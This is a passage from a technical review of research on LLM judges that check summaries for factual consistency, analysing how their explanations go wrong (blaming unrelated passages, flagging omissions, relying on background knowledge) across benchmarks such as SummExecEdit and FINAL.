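Alpaca's answer is a failure under all three schemes, and the two more specific labels are compatible. It is a "misattribution" because the error is not in the announcement, and also "overlooked information" because the article does contain the announcement. An explanation that blames the wrong passage could also rest on a missed deduction or an overly literal reading, so readers cannot convert the 45.4% for misattribution into a share of any category in FINAL.

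The term "unrelated additions" is too mild for Claude's answer. The remark about loyalty is a false accusation, and an editor who believed it would delete a true statement. Thorat and colleagues put such accusations in the same category as harmless digressions, and the label "partly correct" also fails to distinguish them. FINAL separates the two claims, credits the one about the pronoun and counts the one about loyalty against the judge.

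LLaMA's answer only misquotes the article. It makes no claim about the summary, so it is hard to classify. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* reports that models that gave unrelated answers sometimes quoted facts the summary had left out and sometimes wrote a new summary. The "unrelated" label therefore includes some answers that mistake an omission for an error, but there is no way to tell how many.

### Faults that fit none of the labels

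An explanation can also cite the right words but describe the error wrongly. The Apollo summary gives Armstrong's age as 39, but the source gives 38. Suppose a judge writes, "The summary gives Armstrong's age as 39, but the source has 41." An editor who relied on this explanation would change the age to 41, which is also wrong.

None of the four faults from Thorat and colleagues fits this answer. It identifies the right part of the summary as wrong, adds nothing irrelevant, doesn't mention an omission and is clear. It should probably count as incorrect under *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, because the annotators' guidelines require an explanation to both identify the error and explain it correctly. It would get full credit in FINAL, where the grader matches two descriptions if they refer to the same faulty information in the summary, "regardless of wording or reasoning". Some items that FINAL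 counts as correct may therefore misreport the source, and the published scores don't show how many.

FINAL also has no category for vagueness. An unclear item either matches a reference error or counts as a false alarm, depending on how generously the grader reads it.

*CANDY* (2025), a benchmark for fact-checking Chinese misinformation, has a longer list of faults. One is logical inconsistency, where an explanation contradicts itself. A judge would do this if it wrote that the source and the summary both give Armstrong's age as 38 and that the age is therefore wrong. Another is overgeneralised reasoning, where a model speculates from broad or superficial criteria because it lacks direct evidence. This should happen less often when the judge has the source, but a judge that rejected a summary for sounding sensational would be reasoning this way. None of the three schemes for summaries has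 a label for this fault.

### What the percentages count

Thorat and colleagues recorded only the first fault they found in each explanation, so the shares add up to 100% but depend on the order in which an explanation presents its points. Claude's answer about Berry starts with the pronoun, so the objection to the loyalty looks like an addition to a correct explanation. If Claude had started with the loyalty, the same two claims could have counted as misattribution.

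The rule also hides faults that occur together. An explanation that places the error in an unrelated passage and then lists a missing detail as a fault counts only as misattribution. The 15.4% for omission confusion is therefore a minimum, and the share of these explanations that mention an omission as a fault could be considerably higher.

The two samples also differ. Every explanation in Thorat and colleagues' sample concerns a summary with a planted error, while FINAL's false alarms include objections to faithful summaries, which contain no real error for the judge to confuse with something else.

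The precision figures that Peisakhovsky and colleagues report allow a rough estimate of how many false alarms are of this kind. Removing the faithful summaries raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's precision but left its recall unchanged. For every 100 correct items, the number of false alarms thus fell from about 52 to 33:

```
false alarms per correct item = 1 / precision − 1

all summaries:               1 / 0.66 − 1 = 0.52
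inconsistent summaries only: 1 / 0.75 − 1 = 0.33

share from faithful summaries = (0.52 − 0.33) / 0.52 ≈ 35%
```

The same calculation gives about 37% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 23% for Llama 3.1 405B. Only about 20% of the summaries in the benchmark are faithful, so disproportionately many of the first three models' false alarms were on faithful summaries. These figures come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. If the hand-sorted false alarms came from similar runs, SummExecEdit does not measure about a third of them.

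The two studies also use different units of counting. A judge that lists five omissions for one summary can add as many as five false alarms to FINAL, but at most one explanation to the 350. Omissions can therefore be among the two most common faults in one study and only the third most common in the other without contradiction.

### Treating an omission as an error

Omission confusion is striking in FINAL because the prompts warned against it. One prompt told the judges to look for factual inconsistencies "and no other types of mistakes, such as omission". The judges listed omissions anyway, which Peisakhovsky and colleagues take as a sign that the models have limited ability to follow instructions. The prompts in SummExecEdit contain no such warning. The judge has to decide whether the summary is factually correct and consistent with the document, and must work out that missing details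 do not matter.

Most omission complaints are easy to recognise by wording such as "fails to mention", but an explanation worded this way can also identify a real error. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the summary presents a travel expert's opinion about airlines as fact. A judge might write that the summary leaves out whose opinion it was, and this would identify a real error because the missing attribution is what makes the summary wrong. It is therefore useful to check whether the omission makes something in the summary untrue.

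If judges treated omissions as errors, they should reject summaries more often when an important fact is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using clinical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They removed one fact from a note and compared the judge's verdicts on the damaged and complete versions. A judge from the GPT family, asked only whether the transcript supported the note, flagged complete notes almost as often (8.9%) as notes with an omission (9.6%).

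When the judge was also asked to check for completeness, it flagged more notes but was not much better at telling which ones had omissions. It flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission and 31.8% of the complete ones.

The study measured verdicts, not explanations, and its judges had to answer without reasoning first. Even so, its results suggest a way to understand omission complaints. Any summary leaves out most of its source, so a judge that needs something to object to can always find a missing detail, even if it hadn't noticed any particular gap and the detail is unimportant. An omission complaint may then reveal very little about the quality of the summary. Nobody has tested this interpretation on explanations of summary errors.

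Fox and colleagues also examined a judge they use in production, whose prompt includes the line "omissions are NOT errors". The judge flagged 16.4% of the notes with an omission when the prompt included this line and 13.1% when it did not, so the line does not explain why the judge left most of them unflagged. In FINAL, a similar instruction failed to prevent omission complaints. These results give little reason to trust a one-line warning against flagging omissions.

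### Silence or a plausible falsehood

The models in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* failed in different ways. OpenAI's Curie-001, Davinci-001 and Davinci-002 tended to give no explanation, although the prompt asked for one. Ada-001, LLaMA-13B and Cohere's Command-XL mostly digressed. MPT-7B-Chat and Dolly-v2-12B gave plausible-sounding explanations that contained factual errors or invalid logic.

These differences partly match differences in the models' training. The paper classes four of the six silent or digressing models as foundation models, which had learned to continue text but had not been further trained to follow instructions. Both models that produced plausible falsehoods had received this further training. It may have taught them to answer the question without making them able to answer it correctly. Eight models are too few to establish this, and Davinci-002 and Command-XL do not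 fit the pattern.

Thorat and colleagues, who tested mostly newer models, found no link between the kind of fault and the model or prompt. Their judges had to fill in an explanation field whenever they reported an error, which probably prevented most of the missing and off-topic explanations that had distinguished the older models. Different models made similar mistakes about the same summary, so a second judge that gives the same explanation is only weak confirmation.

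*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* argues that giving no explanation may be better than giving a plausible but wrong one. Its example is Davinci-003, which gave correct explanations about as often as MPT-7B-Chat (24% and 21%) but, when it failed, was far more likely to give no explanation.

A simplified example shows why this could matter. Suppose each model flags 100 summaries, Davinci-003 gives an explanation only when it has a correct one, and MPT-7B-Chat always gives one. A reader would see 24 explanations from Davinci-003, all correct, and 100 from MPT-7B-Chat, of which 79 were wrong, with nothing to distinguish them from the rest. The two models give about the same number of correct explanations, but a reader can act only on Davinci-003's. The real models did not fit these assumptions exactly, and the paper did not test how their explanations affected readers.

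In the same paper, however, GPT-4's explanations allowed an annotator to find the 80 mislabelled summaries in AggreFact. If GPT-4 had returned only verdicts, all 101 of its objections to summaries labelled consistent would have looked like false alarms. The other 21 explanations were wrong, but they were still useful because each made a specific claim that the annotator could check against the article and reject.

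Withholding a partly correct explanation also loses the correct part. If Claude 1.3 had given no answer about Berry because its confidence about the loyalty was low, it would also have left out the correct point about the pronoun. More than a quarter of the faulty explanations that Thorat and colleagues sorted also contain a correct one.

A wrong explanation is therefore riskier than none for a reader who will edit the summary without opening the source, but often better than none for a reader who will check. Some kinds take longer to check than others. A reader can dismiss most omission complaints without looking at the source, and can refute Alpaca's claim that Berry made no announcement with a quick search of the article. A missed deduction takes more work, because the reader has to find two passages and see what follows from them. The case for giving no explanation is strongest for missed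 deductions, because they also look well founded.

### Wrong explanations written by people

People make many of the same mistakes. Some of Tang and colleagues' annotators confused incompleteness with inconsistency despite practice sessions and individual feedback. The task may have encouraged this, because the annotators also had to rate how relevant each summary was to its topic and keep the two standards apart while reading the same text.

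The human explanations behind FINAL come from DeFacto, a dataset that Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) describe in *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the workers first had to pass a test. Each worker read a news article and a machine-written summary, decided whether the summary was consistent with the article, explained the decision and selected one sentence from the article as evidence. If the summary contained an error, the worker wrote instructions for fixing it and then corrected the summary.

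For 100 of the summaries, three workers did the task independently. Their agreement was 0.53 on whether the summary contained any error, but only 0.19 on whether it contained an error that misrepresented something in the article, as opposed to adding something new. They selected the same sentence as evidence 44% of the time. A judge is therefore not necessarily wrong just because it cites a different passage from a human annotator.

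Only a quarter of these explanations went into FINAL unchanged, which makes them look worse than they were. Peisakhovsky and colleagues analysed the changes for 400 summaries with 655 errors:

| What the researchers had to do | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 161 | 25% |
| Copy the error out of an explanation that listed several | 319 | 49% |
| Separate errors that the explanation had merged | 24 | 4% |
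| Clarify a vague description | 53 | 8% |
| Remove irrelevant information | 37 | 6% |
| Remove a wrong claim | 21 | 3% |
| Add an error that the explanation had left out | 17 | 3% |
| Discard the summary as almost entirely unrelated to the article | 23 | 4% |

Most of the changes were to format, because FINAL requires one error per item and the workers had written for a different purpose. Vague, irrelevant, wrong or missing content accounts for 128 of the 655 cases, or about 20%.

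One worker's wrong claim could easily be listed among the model errors. A summary states that almost half of the school closures in Wales over the past decade were in rural areas. According to the article, 89 of 157 closures between the school years 2006–07 and 2015–16 were in mainly rural areas. The worker objected that the article does not describe 2006 as ten years ago and does not put the rural share below half. The second objection is right, since 89 of 157 is 57%. The first is a missed deduction, because the dates span a decade. Under the other schemes, the explanation is partly correct, and its first fault is an objection to a true statement.

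The workers, however, overlooked errors more often than they made wrong claims. Only 3% of the human cases involved a wrong claim, while a quarter of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's items matched no known error even when every summary contained one. After the first round of corrections, the workers' explanations yielded 76% of the errors that FINAL eventually listed, compared with 67% for Claude. This comparison favours the workers, because the researchers built the list from the workers' explanations.

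Imperfect explanations can still help to repair a summary. An explanation that mentions only one of two errors is a poor reference for grading a judge, but an editor can still use it to fix that error. Liu and colleagues trained T0pp, a language model with 11 billion parameters, to correct the faulty summaries, and scored the results with an automatic measure of factual consistency. The original summaries scored 0.70. The model's corrections scored 0.84 when it was given only the article and the summary, and 0.90 when it was also given the worker's explanation. The workers' own corrections scored 0.91.

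## Explanations that blame an unrelated passage

Misattribution was the most common of the four faults that Thorat and colleagues recorded. It is also the worst for an editor, because an explanation that blames the wrong passage directs them to a statement that needs no change. A vague explanation may still lead the editor to the error, and a complaint about an omission is usually easy to dismiss.

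An explanation misattributes the error if nothing is wrong with the passage it blames. In the Apollo summary, a judge that objects to the landing date gives a correct explanation because the date is wrong, even if a benchmark lists only the mistake in Armstrong's age. A judge that objects that Aldrin never landed on the Moon misattributes the error, because the summary is right that he did.

### Wrong words and wrong evidence

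To explain an error fully, a judge has to identify the faulty words in the summary and the words in the source that show the fault. It can go wrong in either text. It can also get both right and then accuse something else. The answers in this table are invented:

| Explanation | Problem | What a trusting editor would do |
|---|---|---|
| "Only Armstrong landed on the Moon." | Blames a true statement | Remove Aldrin from the landing and leave both errors |
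| "Armstrong was not 39, because the source gives 39 as Aldrin's age." | Blames the right words but cites the wrong evidence | Look at the right words without learning that Armstrong was 38 |
| "Armstrong was 38, not 39, and Aldrin never landed on the Moon." | Adds a false complaint to a correct explanation | Correct the age and remove a true statement |

The answer that is only about the Moon landing is the one pure case of misattribution. The answer that cites Aldrin's age finds a real error, but his age isn't evidence of it, because two men can be the same age. The words "Neil Armstrong, 38" prove the error. In the last answer, only the complaint about Aldrin meets both conditions.

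### What the 45.4% counts

Thorat and colleagues sorted 350 flawed explanations and found that 45.4% of them (about 159) blamed an unrelated passage. This percentage applies only to the flawed explanations, not to all explanations.

The paper also describes the category in two ways. Its abstract mentions unrelated parts of the summary, while its results section mentions an unrelated part of "the summary or the document". Under the broader description, some of the 159 explanations may have blamed the right words in the summary but cited the wrong passage in the document. The paper doesn't give separate numbers for unrelated passages in the summary and in the document.

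The published counts allow a rough estimate of the overall rate. The paper gives human scores for 847 explanations from 14 models, and these explanations together fell 274 points short of full marks. A wrong explanation loses one point and a partly correct one loses half a point, so between 274 and 548 of the 847 were flawed. If 45.4% of the flawed ones were misattributions, the overall rate was between 15% and 29%:

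```
if every flawed explanation was wrong:          0.454 × 274 / 847 = 15%
if every flawed explanation was partly correct: 0.454 × 548 / 847 = 29%
```

The shares of the other faults help narrow this range. Suppose graders gave half credit for unrelated additions and vague explanations, which made up 39.2% of the 350, and none for misattribution and omission confusion. The average flawed explanation would then lose 0.804 points, so about 341 of the 847 explanations would be flawed. That is close to the 350 that the researchers sorted, which may therefore have been nearly all the flawed ones. On these assumptions, about 18% of all the explanations were misattributions. The researchers graded around 1,200 explanations, so even if none of the unsorted ones had this fault, the rate would be about 13%.

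This average covers very different models. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo together lost 26 points on 181 explanations, while Llama 3 8B lost 39.5 points on 76. Under the same assumptions, the misattribution rate is about 8% for the three stronger models and 29% for Llama 3 8B. These estimates also depend on every model having the same mix of faults, and the paper doesn't publish the numbers for each model.

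The prompts may matter too. Nearly two thirds of the 847 explanations came from the prompt that tells the judge the summary contains an error, so the judge had to blame something. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested the effect of such a hint on summaries that all contained errors. With the hint, precision fell from 0.77 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, from 0.72 to 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 0.65 to 0.58 for Llama 3.1 405B, but stayed at 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Asking an open question might therefore somewhat reduce misattribution on faulty summaries, though it would also produce objections to faithful ones.

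In the paper's description of misattribution, an explanation would "focus on" an unrelated part. The phrase refers to the explanation's subject, not to attention weights, the numbers inside a transformer that set how much each token draws on each other token. A judge might draw heavily on Armstrong's age while producing its verdict and then write about Aldrin. Thorat and colleagues used the models through commercial interfaces that do not expose attention weights, and none of the studies in this section looked inside a model.

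### Why a correct verdict hides the failure

A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count the judge's answer as correct when it rejects the Apollo summary because of Aldrin. "Inconsistent" is the right verdict if the summary contains any error, even if the judge objected to something else. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* describes models that make this mistake as "right for the wrong reasons".

An experiment in the same paper shows how little a correct verdict can reveal. The researchers asked models about one error type at a time in the same 125 faulty sentences. When asked about wrong pronouns, for example, a model had to ignore wrong dates and numbers. GPT-4 found 24 of the 25 pronoun errors, but only 19.8% of its "yes" answers were right, compared with 20% for a model that answered "yes" every time. These figures imply that GPT-4 answered "yes" for about 121 of the 125 sentences, including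 about 97 with no pronoun error.

GPT-4 also did well on ordinary verdicts for this material, so it could identify these sentences as faulty, but it didn't separate the pronoun errors from the others. These results come from a 2023 model with short prompts, and the model may have misunderstood the question. Still, a test of only whether each sentence contained an error would have missed the problem.

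False alarms can also be used to estimate how many correct verdicts might be lucky. A judge that objects to true statements in SummExecEdit's faithful summaries will probably object to similar statements in the edited ones. Claude 3 Opus flagged 25% of the faithful summaries. If it would have flagged the same share of the inconsistent ones even without the planted errors, up to 25 of every 67 correct detections, or 37%, may have been unrelated to those errors.

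| Judge | Correct detections that false alarms could explain | Credit lost on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 69% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 37% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 21% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 31% |

The two columns are similar for most of these judges, as expected if some detections are false alarms on summaries that happen to contain an error. The clear exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rarely flagged faithful summaries but still lost 31% of the credit for its explanations, so something other than false alarms must explain the loss. The calculation is rough for every judge, because a judge may omit a false complaint when it detects the real error, and because the faithful and inconsistent summaries are not matched pairs.

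The right verdict is also easier to reach when a summary contains more errors, because the judge needs to detect only one of them. In the older SummEdits benchmark, the tested models' average accuracy rose from 59.2% for edited summaries with one type of error to 74.1% for those with four.

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a similar problem in a different task. Judges checked whether a cited document was still in force, with access to the texts and to a publisher's record of replacements. They did nearly as well as a simple lookup when the record was correct. When the researchers removed some replacements from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than with the texts alone, usually without comment. The paper notes that a test that used a correct record and counted any finding as a success would not have revealed this.

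### What happens when a program acts on the explanation

Suppose a publisher uses a judge to check summaries and a second model to correct them. The Apollo summary, in simplified wording, goes in like this:

> Armstrong and Aldrin, both 39, took part in Apollo 11 and landed on the Moon on July 16, 1969.

The judge calls it inconsistent and explains that only Armstrong landed on the Moon. The second model receives the summary and this explanation, does what the explanation implies, and returns:

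> Armstrong and Aldrin, both 39, took part in Apollo 11, and only Armstrong landed on the Moon, on July 16, 1969.

The summary had two errors and now has three. If the publisher runs the judge again, the judge may well accept the new version because it matches the judge's misreading of the source. The publisher's records would then show that an error was found and fixed.

No study of summary judges appears to have measured how often their explanations blame an unrelated passage. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes a system for correcting texts that models had written from source documents, including summaries. One model flagged 916 texts as faulty. A program split each text into single claims, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source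 supported each claim. If the probability was below 0.5, the system deleted the claim, rewrote it, or replaced it with words from the source. The system used no written explanations, but it depended on the same ability to locate an error.

Human annotators had already marked the unsupported passages in these texts. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 2,584 of the claims sent for repair to these annotations. Only 1,035 of them (40%) contained a marked error, so the system sent 1,549 apparently sound claims for repair. But it also caught most of the faulty claims, since only 1,206 claims contained a marked error. The usual problem was that a sound claim went to repair along with a faulty one. The Apollo outcome, where the system changes a true statement and leaves the false one, also requires it to miss the real error.

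The system also changed 83.5% of the 176 flagged texts in which annotators had found no error. When it repaired by deletion, it removed an average of 2.69 claims from each text it changed. The researchers say they can't tell whether these changes damaged sound texts or removed errors that the annotators had missed.

In one example, the system corrected a claim using the wrong source passage. A restaurant description called the ambiance classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements. The system judged this claim unsupported and replaced it with a sentence from the source about the menu being too scattered. The new sentence agrees with the source but doesn't correct anything about the ambiance.

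Automatic scores can make such a system look better than it is. Deletion produced the largest fall in the share of texts that other models judged to contain unsupported content, with drops of 39 percentage points for one judge, 26 for another and 4 for a third. Such a measure does not penalise the removal of true statements, because a shorter text contains less that a judge could flag as unsupported.

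### Could the blamed passage contain a second error?

A judge that seems to blame an unrelated passage may have found a real error that the benchmark doesn't list. This objection is serious, because Peisakhovsky and colleagues found overlooked errors in 26% of the supposedly consistent summaries they checked for FINAL. Only about 18% of the explanations in SummExecEdit were misattributions, so if 26% of its summaries also had a second, unlisted error, those errors could in principle account for every one. How strong the objection is therefore depends on how carefully people checked the summaries before a model edited them.

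The annotators for *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* checked these summaries more carefully than usual. In the five kinds of text where ChatGPT had written the original summaries, they rejected 17.8% of them for factual errors. An annotator who accepted a summary then judged whether each of its many edited versions was still consistent with the source, and so had repeated chances to notice an error in the original.

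At least 20% of the edited summaries for each kind of text had more than one annotator. The annotators' agreement was 0.92 after the researchers removed borderline cases. An annotator who noticed an overlooked error in an original summary should have called even its harmless edits inconsistent. Frequent oversights would therefore have lowered the agreement, unless the annotators all missed the same errors.

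The editing could also have introduced a second error. In the sample that Thorat and colleagues checked by hand, 87% of GPT-4 Turbo's edits and 92% of Claude 3 Opus's changed only one element. Some of the others may contain two errors, only one of which the reference explanation describes. But both errors would be in the replaced phrase, so a judge that found the other one would still point to the right part of the summary.

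Annotators' explanations in TofuEval matched over 95% of the time, but this provides weaker support than it seems. Tang and colleagues calculated the figure only for sentences that both annotators had marked, which were probably the clearest cases. TofuEval's summaries also average 2.7 sentences, so two people can agree about one sentence while another contains a separate error.

FINAL answers the objection better because it added the missing errors to its reference lists before testing any judges. On summaries that all contained errors, the share of complaints that matched nothing on the list still ranged from 23% for GPT-4o to 35% for Llama 3.1 405B. FINAL also confirmed a sample of these false alarms by hand. They include complaints about omissions and wording, so they don't give a rate for misattribution, but they show that judges flag correct passages even when the benchmark lists second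 errors.

Hidden errors may well explain a few of the 159 cases in SummExecEdit, but they are unlikely to explain most, because the original summaries were checked. The paper reports no separate check that the blamed passages were true, so it's impossible to say how many cases hidden errors explain.

### Whether judges find the right evidence

Some newer studies directly measure whether a model finds the right passage. *Averaging Bias* (2026) does this for passages in the summary. An annotator read 100 summaries from four benchmarks and labelled each of their 492 sentences as faithful, unfaithful or unclear, without seeing any model's answers. Qwen3-32B's labels differed from the annotator's on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B's labels differed on up to 28.6%.

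The summaries had about five sentences each. At these rates, Qwen3-32B would misjudge at least one sentence in 41% to 54% of such summaries if its mistakes were independent. It would miss some errors and wrongly flag some faithful sentences, and the disagreement rate doesn't separate the two.

For passages in the source, the most relevant test is in *CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025), which studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model had to decide whether a source supported a claim. In one condition it received no instructions on how to decide, and in the other it had to split the claim into smaller ones, find evidence in the source for or against each, and combine the results.

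Two of the researchers read the models' reasoning for 20 claims from TofuEval and 20 from ClaimVerify, a fact-checking dataset. They gave a model credit for each smaller claim if the model cited evidence that justified its decision or correctly found no evidence in the source.

| | DeepSeek-R1, no instructions | DeepSeek-R1, instructed | QwQ-32B, no instructions | QwQ-32B, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
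| Right evidence | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Right decision on each smaller claim | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Without instructions, both models made the right decision more often than they cited the right evidence, by 13 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for QwQ-32B. So in at least that share of cases, the model decided correctly about a smaller claim while its evidence was wrong or missing.

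Eliav and colleagues' measure does not separate wrong evidence from missing evidence. Nothing prompted models without instructions to cite evidence, so much of the rise from about 0.7 to almost 1 may come from models citing evidence they had previously left out. The initial score therefore doesn't show that they cited the wrong passages 30% of the time.

The near-perfect scores also come from only 40 claims, and QwQ-32B's scores seem too high to represent the task as a whole. A model that judged 99% of the smaller claims correctly, and always combined them correctly, should almost always reach the right verdict. But the instructed QwQ-32B was right only 79.8% of the time on TofuEval and 72.4% on ClaimVerify, which are larger test sets. The 40 claims may have been unusually easy, or the researchers may have disagreed with some of the datasets' labels.

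## Why explanations go wrong

Researchers have tested some of the proposed causes by changing one thing and running the judge again, but have only inferred others from the judges' mistakes. Most of the experiments measured whether judges detected errors, and few examined the judges' explanations. Missed errors still matter here because a judge can miss the real error in a summary and reject the summary for another reason, as in the invented complaint about Aldrin.

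### What the judge already knows

Background knowledge is the cause with the best experimental support. Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted by hand 150 missed errors from each of the four judges they tested on FINAL. For every judge, the largest group was information that is true but absent from the source, such as the name Ryugu in the summary of the asteroid mission. Of GPT-4o's 150 missed errors, 102 were true additions and 17 were false additions.

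The summaries may contain more true additions than false ones, so these counts don't show that judges miss the additions because they are true. The researchers therefore ran two further tests.

The first test checked whether GPT-4o knew the facts it had failed to flag. Annotators turned each addition into a question with the addition as its answer. In the paper's example, the source describes Armstrong's walk on the Moon without giving a date, and the summary dates it to July 20, 1969. The question asks when Armstrong first walked on the Moon, and the proposed answer is that date. GPT-4o was told to reply "A" if the answer was correct and "B" if it was incorrect. The researchers asked ten times, then swapped the letters' meanings and asked ten more times, in case the model favoured one letter. The average is called P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. P(True)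 was close to 1 for most of the true additions that GPT-4o had missed.

P(True) shows that GPT-4o knew these facts, but not that knowing them made it miss the additions. The researchers measured only the additions it missed, and it may have been equally familiar with the ones it caught.

In the second test, annotators replaced each true addition with a similar false one. For example, if a summary correctly placed protests in London but the source named no city, they might substitute another British city. The source supports neither version, so a judge that relied only on the source should treat them alike. The judge had missed every true addition, but it caught 88.1% of the false ones.

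This is good evidence that knowledge interferes with checking, although 88.1% probably overstates how much. The test began with errors that the judge had already missed once, and a judge's answers vary from run to run. If it missed such additions half the time by chance, it would catch about 50% of them on a second run with the same summaries. The paper reports no such run, so this rate is unknown. A false version may also be easier to catch from the source alone. For example, if an article about protests in London mentions a London street, a summary that moves the protests to Leeds would contradict the article.

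The judge may also have rejected some false versions for the wrong reason. If a summary says the spacecraft landed on the asteroid Bennu, a judge can easily reject it using background knowledge that the asteroid was Ryugu. But the explanation "the asteroid was Ryugu, not Bennu" would misdescribe the error, because the source doesn't name the asteroid. FINAL would still give full credit, since its grader doesn't assess the judge's reasoning.

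Knowledge can cause false alarms too. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that check answers against a reference answer. They replaced the references with wrong ones, in one case changing the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. A judge that follows its instructions should then accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

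GPT-4o often failed to do this. Its accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points, depending on the question set, when the new reference was a random item of the same type, and by 8 to 22 points when it was wrong but plausible. Judges were especially likely to reject answers that matched the wrong reference. Accuracy hardly changed when Lee and colleagues chose a replacement that matched the judge's beliefs, so the drop was caused by the conflict with those beliefs rather than by the replacement itself.

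The same kind of mistake with a summary would produce a wrong explanation. If a source describes water as having a smell and the summary repeats this, a judge might reject the summary and explain that water is odorless. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues tested only question answering. It may also apply less to newer models, since GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 2.8 points.

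### Pressure to name an error

A hint that the summary contained an error lowered precision for three of the four judges in FINAL. GPT-4o's precision dropped by 0.07, while its recall rose from 0.51 to 0.55. The table gives estimates, based on the precision and recall of all four judges, of how many items they listed for every 100 known errors. The items counted as false include a few repeats.

| Judge | Real errors, no hint | Real errors, hint | False items, no hint | False items, hint |
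|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51 | 55 | 15 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54 | 54 | 21 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54 | 55 | 29 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67 | 67 | 22 | 22 |

With the hint, GPT-4o listed about two extra false items for each extra real error. Gemini and Llama also listed more false items but found almost no extra real errors, and Claude's results didn't change. The prompt with the hint also no longer let the judge answer "None" if it found no errors, so the experiment can't show which change mattered more.

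In another pair of runs, each judge first gave its own verdict and then listed errors only for the summaries it had called inconsistent, so the hint only repeated what the judge had already concluded. Precision then fell by 0.02 instead of 0.07 for GPT-4o and Llama, and by 0.06 instead of 0.08 for Gemini. One would expect this if the hint mostly produces false complaints about summaries that the judge would otherwise have passed.

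Suppose a judge would have passed a summary with one error, but the hint rules out that answer. If the judge still doesn't find the error, its explanation must identify a true statement as wrong, cite an omission or be too vague to check, because everything else in the summary is true.

This argument is an inference, and nobody has measured how many wrong explanations arise this way. Thorat and colleagues collected the data needed to do so, because each judge saw the same 2,121 faulty summaries under both prompts. They could have taken the summaries that a judge passed under the open question and counted how often it identified a true statement as the error when told that the summary contained one. Their paper does not report this count. The earlier estimates for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral-7B suggest that a second look does help.

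The open question may create a weaker version of the same pressure, because a judge that has already written "no" must then explain its answer even if it has no specific error to report. This would fit Llama 3.1 8B's many false alarms in SummExecEdit, but no experiment has tested it.

The closest evidence of models flagging the wrong words comes from outside summarization. In *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) altered scientific answers from Reddit, told models that the answers contained errors, and asked them to identify the exact words that were wrong. When the altered words were names or technical terms, GPT-4o located them only 47% of the time. Of 5,826 wrong picks from all the models tested, 61% were unrelated to the real error.

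Wang and colleagues conclude that models focus on words that stand out, but their counts support this only weakly. Technical terms made up 12.5% of the wrong picks and named entities 8.8%, while more general content made up 35.1%. No version of the task let a model answer "no error", so the study can't show whether telling models there was one caused the wrong picks. The models also had no source to check against, which makes the task harder than judging a summary.

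### Misunderstanding the task

Peisakhovsky and colleagues blamed the omission complaints in FINAL on poor instruction following, because the prompts had warned against them. But they didn't compare prompts with and without the warning, so it's unclear whether the warning had any effect.

The pressure to name an error could also explain these complaints. A judge that can recognise that omissions don't count may still report one because it has found nothing else. If so, omission complaints should be more common after a hint and should appear mostly in answers that name no real error. The published results don't break down omission complaints by either factor.

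An example the paper uses to illustrate its grading doesn't fit this account well. A summary says that police in Peru clashed with squatters at a gold mine in the north of the country, but the source doesn't mention Peru, gold or the north. The judge listed the gold and the north as errors, but it also listed the summary's omission of one death and ten injuries among the police. It added this omission even though it had two real errors to report, and it missed the third, the mention of Peru.

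Training may be another cause. People judging a summary usually ask whether it covers the important points, and models have probably seen many reviews that criticise summaries for leaving things out. They may have learned to do the same, and a short instruction may not override that habit. No study has tested whether judges learn the habit from such reviews. The distinction between an omission and an unfaithful statement may also be hard to apply, since some of TofuEval's human annotators confused the two as well.

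### Long sources and irrelevant passages

A long source makes it easier for a judge to overlook the evidence or mistake another passage for it. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested this on summaries of sources made up of several documents or sections. They moved the most relevant part of each source to the beginning, middle or end, and asked GPT-4o each time whether the summary was faithful. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, so guessing would score 50.

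| Collection | Summaries | Original order | Relevant part first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 146 | 57.6 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| ChemSumm (chemistry papers) | 90 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 59.7 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 40 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| MultiNews (news) | 90 | 52.2 | 60.0 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| DiverseSumm (news) | 377 | 57.4 | 55.0 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

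The order clearly affected some verdicts. On MultiNews, where the original order is arbitrary, accuracy differed by up to 7.8 points. But the table gives little support to the common claim that models neglect the middle of a long text. The middle position was the worst of the three in only two of the five collections, and there was a tie in a third. Its average across all five was 61.7, compared with just over 63 for the other two positions. With so few summaries, chance could account for a gap that small.

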